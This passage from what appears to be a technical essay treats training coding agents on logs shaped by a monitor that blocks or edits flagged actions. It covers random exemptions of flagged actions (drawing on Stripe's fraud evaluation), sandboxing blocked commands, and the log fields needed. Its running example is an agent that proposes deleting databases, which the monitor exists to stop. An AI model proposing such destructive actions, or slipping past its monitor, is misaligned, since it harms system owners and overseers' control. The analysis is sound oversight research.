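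The usual training methods for language models don't include this kind of pessimism. Supervised fine-tuning is imitation, which failed in the grid example, and a basic policy gradient doesn't penalize actions that the data doesn't cover. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, but that model may be the one that proposed the deletions.

### Letting a few flagged actions through

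The most direct way to create support is to let a known share of flagged actions pass at random. Manapat (2018) describes in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* how the payments company Stripe does this with payments it suspects are fraudulent. The abstract for another version of the talk warns that if Stripe trained a new fraud model only on payments that the old model had allowed, the new model would mostly learn about the fraud that the old one had missed.

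In Manapat's illustration, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. The system lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 4,000 counts 20 times, because the system let through only one in 20, so the model would have caught an estimated 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to be blocked, so the model detects about 89% of all fraud. The same data can be used to test any number of new models or thresholds.

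The pass rate can differ between flags. Manapat recommends letting more payments through just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest scores. But a payment let through at a rate of one in 10,000 gets a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's rolling 90-day estimates jumped whenever one such payment entered or left the window.

For a coding agent, a 1% pass rate gives weights of up to 100. Letting low-stakes actions through loses little reward. If the trusted model would otherwise edit flagged skips, letting 1% of them through lowers the reward by about 0.0007 per step. Knowing the results of flagged fixes and skips would narrow the bounds from 1.65 to 0.57, without letting any more deletions through.

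If the system makes a new random choice for each flag, long runs can need very large weights. When each flagged proposal has a 1% chance of being let through, a run with three of them has a one-in-a-million chance of passing unchanged, so it needs a weight of a million. Manapat's solution for payments is to allow or block everything in a session together. If the developer exempts 1% of coding sessions in advance, each exempt session is an ordinary on-policy sample, however many flags it contains. A million 20-step sessions would then provide 10,000 samples of the agent acting alone, whereas weighting a million resampled runs gave the equivalent of only about 30.

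The example agent would also delete about 20,000 databases in those exempt sessions, so the developer has to restrict exemptions to projects where a deletion does no damage. The estimate applies only to those projects, because the agent might propose deletions at a different rate when it works on important systems.

### Running or predicting blocked proposals

A developer can run a blocked command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, to see what it would have done. If the agent then continues working in the sandbox, the developer can also see how it responds to any damage, which no overseen log contains. The sandbox needs a copy of the files, databases and services as they were when the agent proposed the command, so the amount of work depends on how much of the environment the developer has to reproduce. Running only a random sample of the blocked proposals would reduce that work.

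The result of running a blocked command in a sandbox may still differ from what would have happened. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* addresses a similar gap in automated trading by following the market after a system rejects a trade. The observed prices are real, but the paper distinguishes them from the outcome the trade would have had. Unlike this method, a sandbox executes the blocked action, but it may lack the production data, other users or outside services that determine the harm. For example, it will show that a command deletes a table, but it may not show that customers lose access to their accounts.

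Predicting the results with a model takes fewer resources but is riskier. In the earlier example, the doubly robust estimator used logged deletions to correct a wrong prediction of their reward. If the overseer blocks every deletion, the log has no results to correct it with, and the estimate stays at 0.35 instead of 0.25. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave their prediction models fewer input features, all the methods that relied on predictions became much less accurate. Sandbox runs and random exceptions can provide results for training and checking such a model.

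### What each step's log must hold

All of these remedies depend on records that a log of executed actions leaves out.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every proposal and discarded draw, with the exact context | Crediting proposals, building preference pairs, penalising flags, running blocked commands in a sandbox |
| Flag score and flag probability | Importance weights, detecting missing support, bounds based on the score |
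| Exception rate and the result of the random choice | Exact weights for flagged actions that passed |
| Branch taken: passed, edited, redrawn, approved, replaced or ended | Choosing the right weight formula, separating interrupted runs from finished ones |
| Author of each part of the executed text | Leaving edits out of the loss, calculating weights under editing |
| Versions of the agent, overseer and editor | Recomputing probabilities, comparing overseers |
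| Token probabilities under the agent and the editor | Correcting for stale samples, software mismatch and edits |
| Information shown to a human reviewer | Checking whether approvals depended on facts missing from the agent's context |
| Result of each executed action and the final return | Estimating rewards, training and checking outcome models |

The log needs separate entries for the score and the probability because a command that scores 95 out of 100 isn't necessarily flagged 95% of the time. With a fixed threshold, the monitor may always flag it. If the monitor is a language model whose answers vary, the developer can estimate the probability by running it repeatedly on the same proposal. With 100 repetitions and a true value of 95%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, enough to change the weight of a deletion under editing from 20 to about 14 or 36. With a deliberate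 exception rate, the developer knows the rate exactly because they set it.

Stripe records the original score, the probability of letting the payment through, the original decision and the decision that took effect. An agent's log must record more because the overseer can replace an action as well as block it, and because each action changes the later states. TRIAD's lasting history omits rejected plans, so it would leave out most of what the table lists. Claude Code's history is enough to assign credit to a refused proposal but not to calculate a weight.

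Developers can reconstruct only some of these records later. They can add outcome predictions to an old log, and can recompute token probabilities if the model versions and training software still exist. They can't recover a discarded proposal that the system didn't save, or the flag probability of a monitor they replaced without keeping a copy. Random exceptions have to be made while the agent is running, because no later analysis can recover the result of a command that never ran.
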